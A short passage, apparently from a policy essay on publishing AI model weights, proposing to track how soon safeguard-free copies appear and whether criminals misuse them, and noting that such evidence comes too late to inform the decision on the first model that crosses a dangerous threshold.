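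After a model's weights are published, researchers could track how soon copies without safeguards appear, how widely people use them, and whether criminals use them for crimes that a hosted model would have refused to assist. If such crimes stayed rare for models of a given ability, publishing others of that ability would look much less risky. This evidence would come too late to inform the decision to publish the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold, which would still have to rest on tests and on what people had learned from hosting that model.
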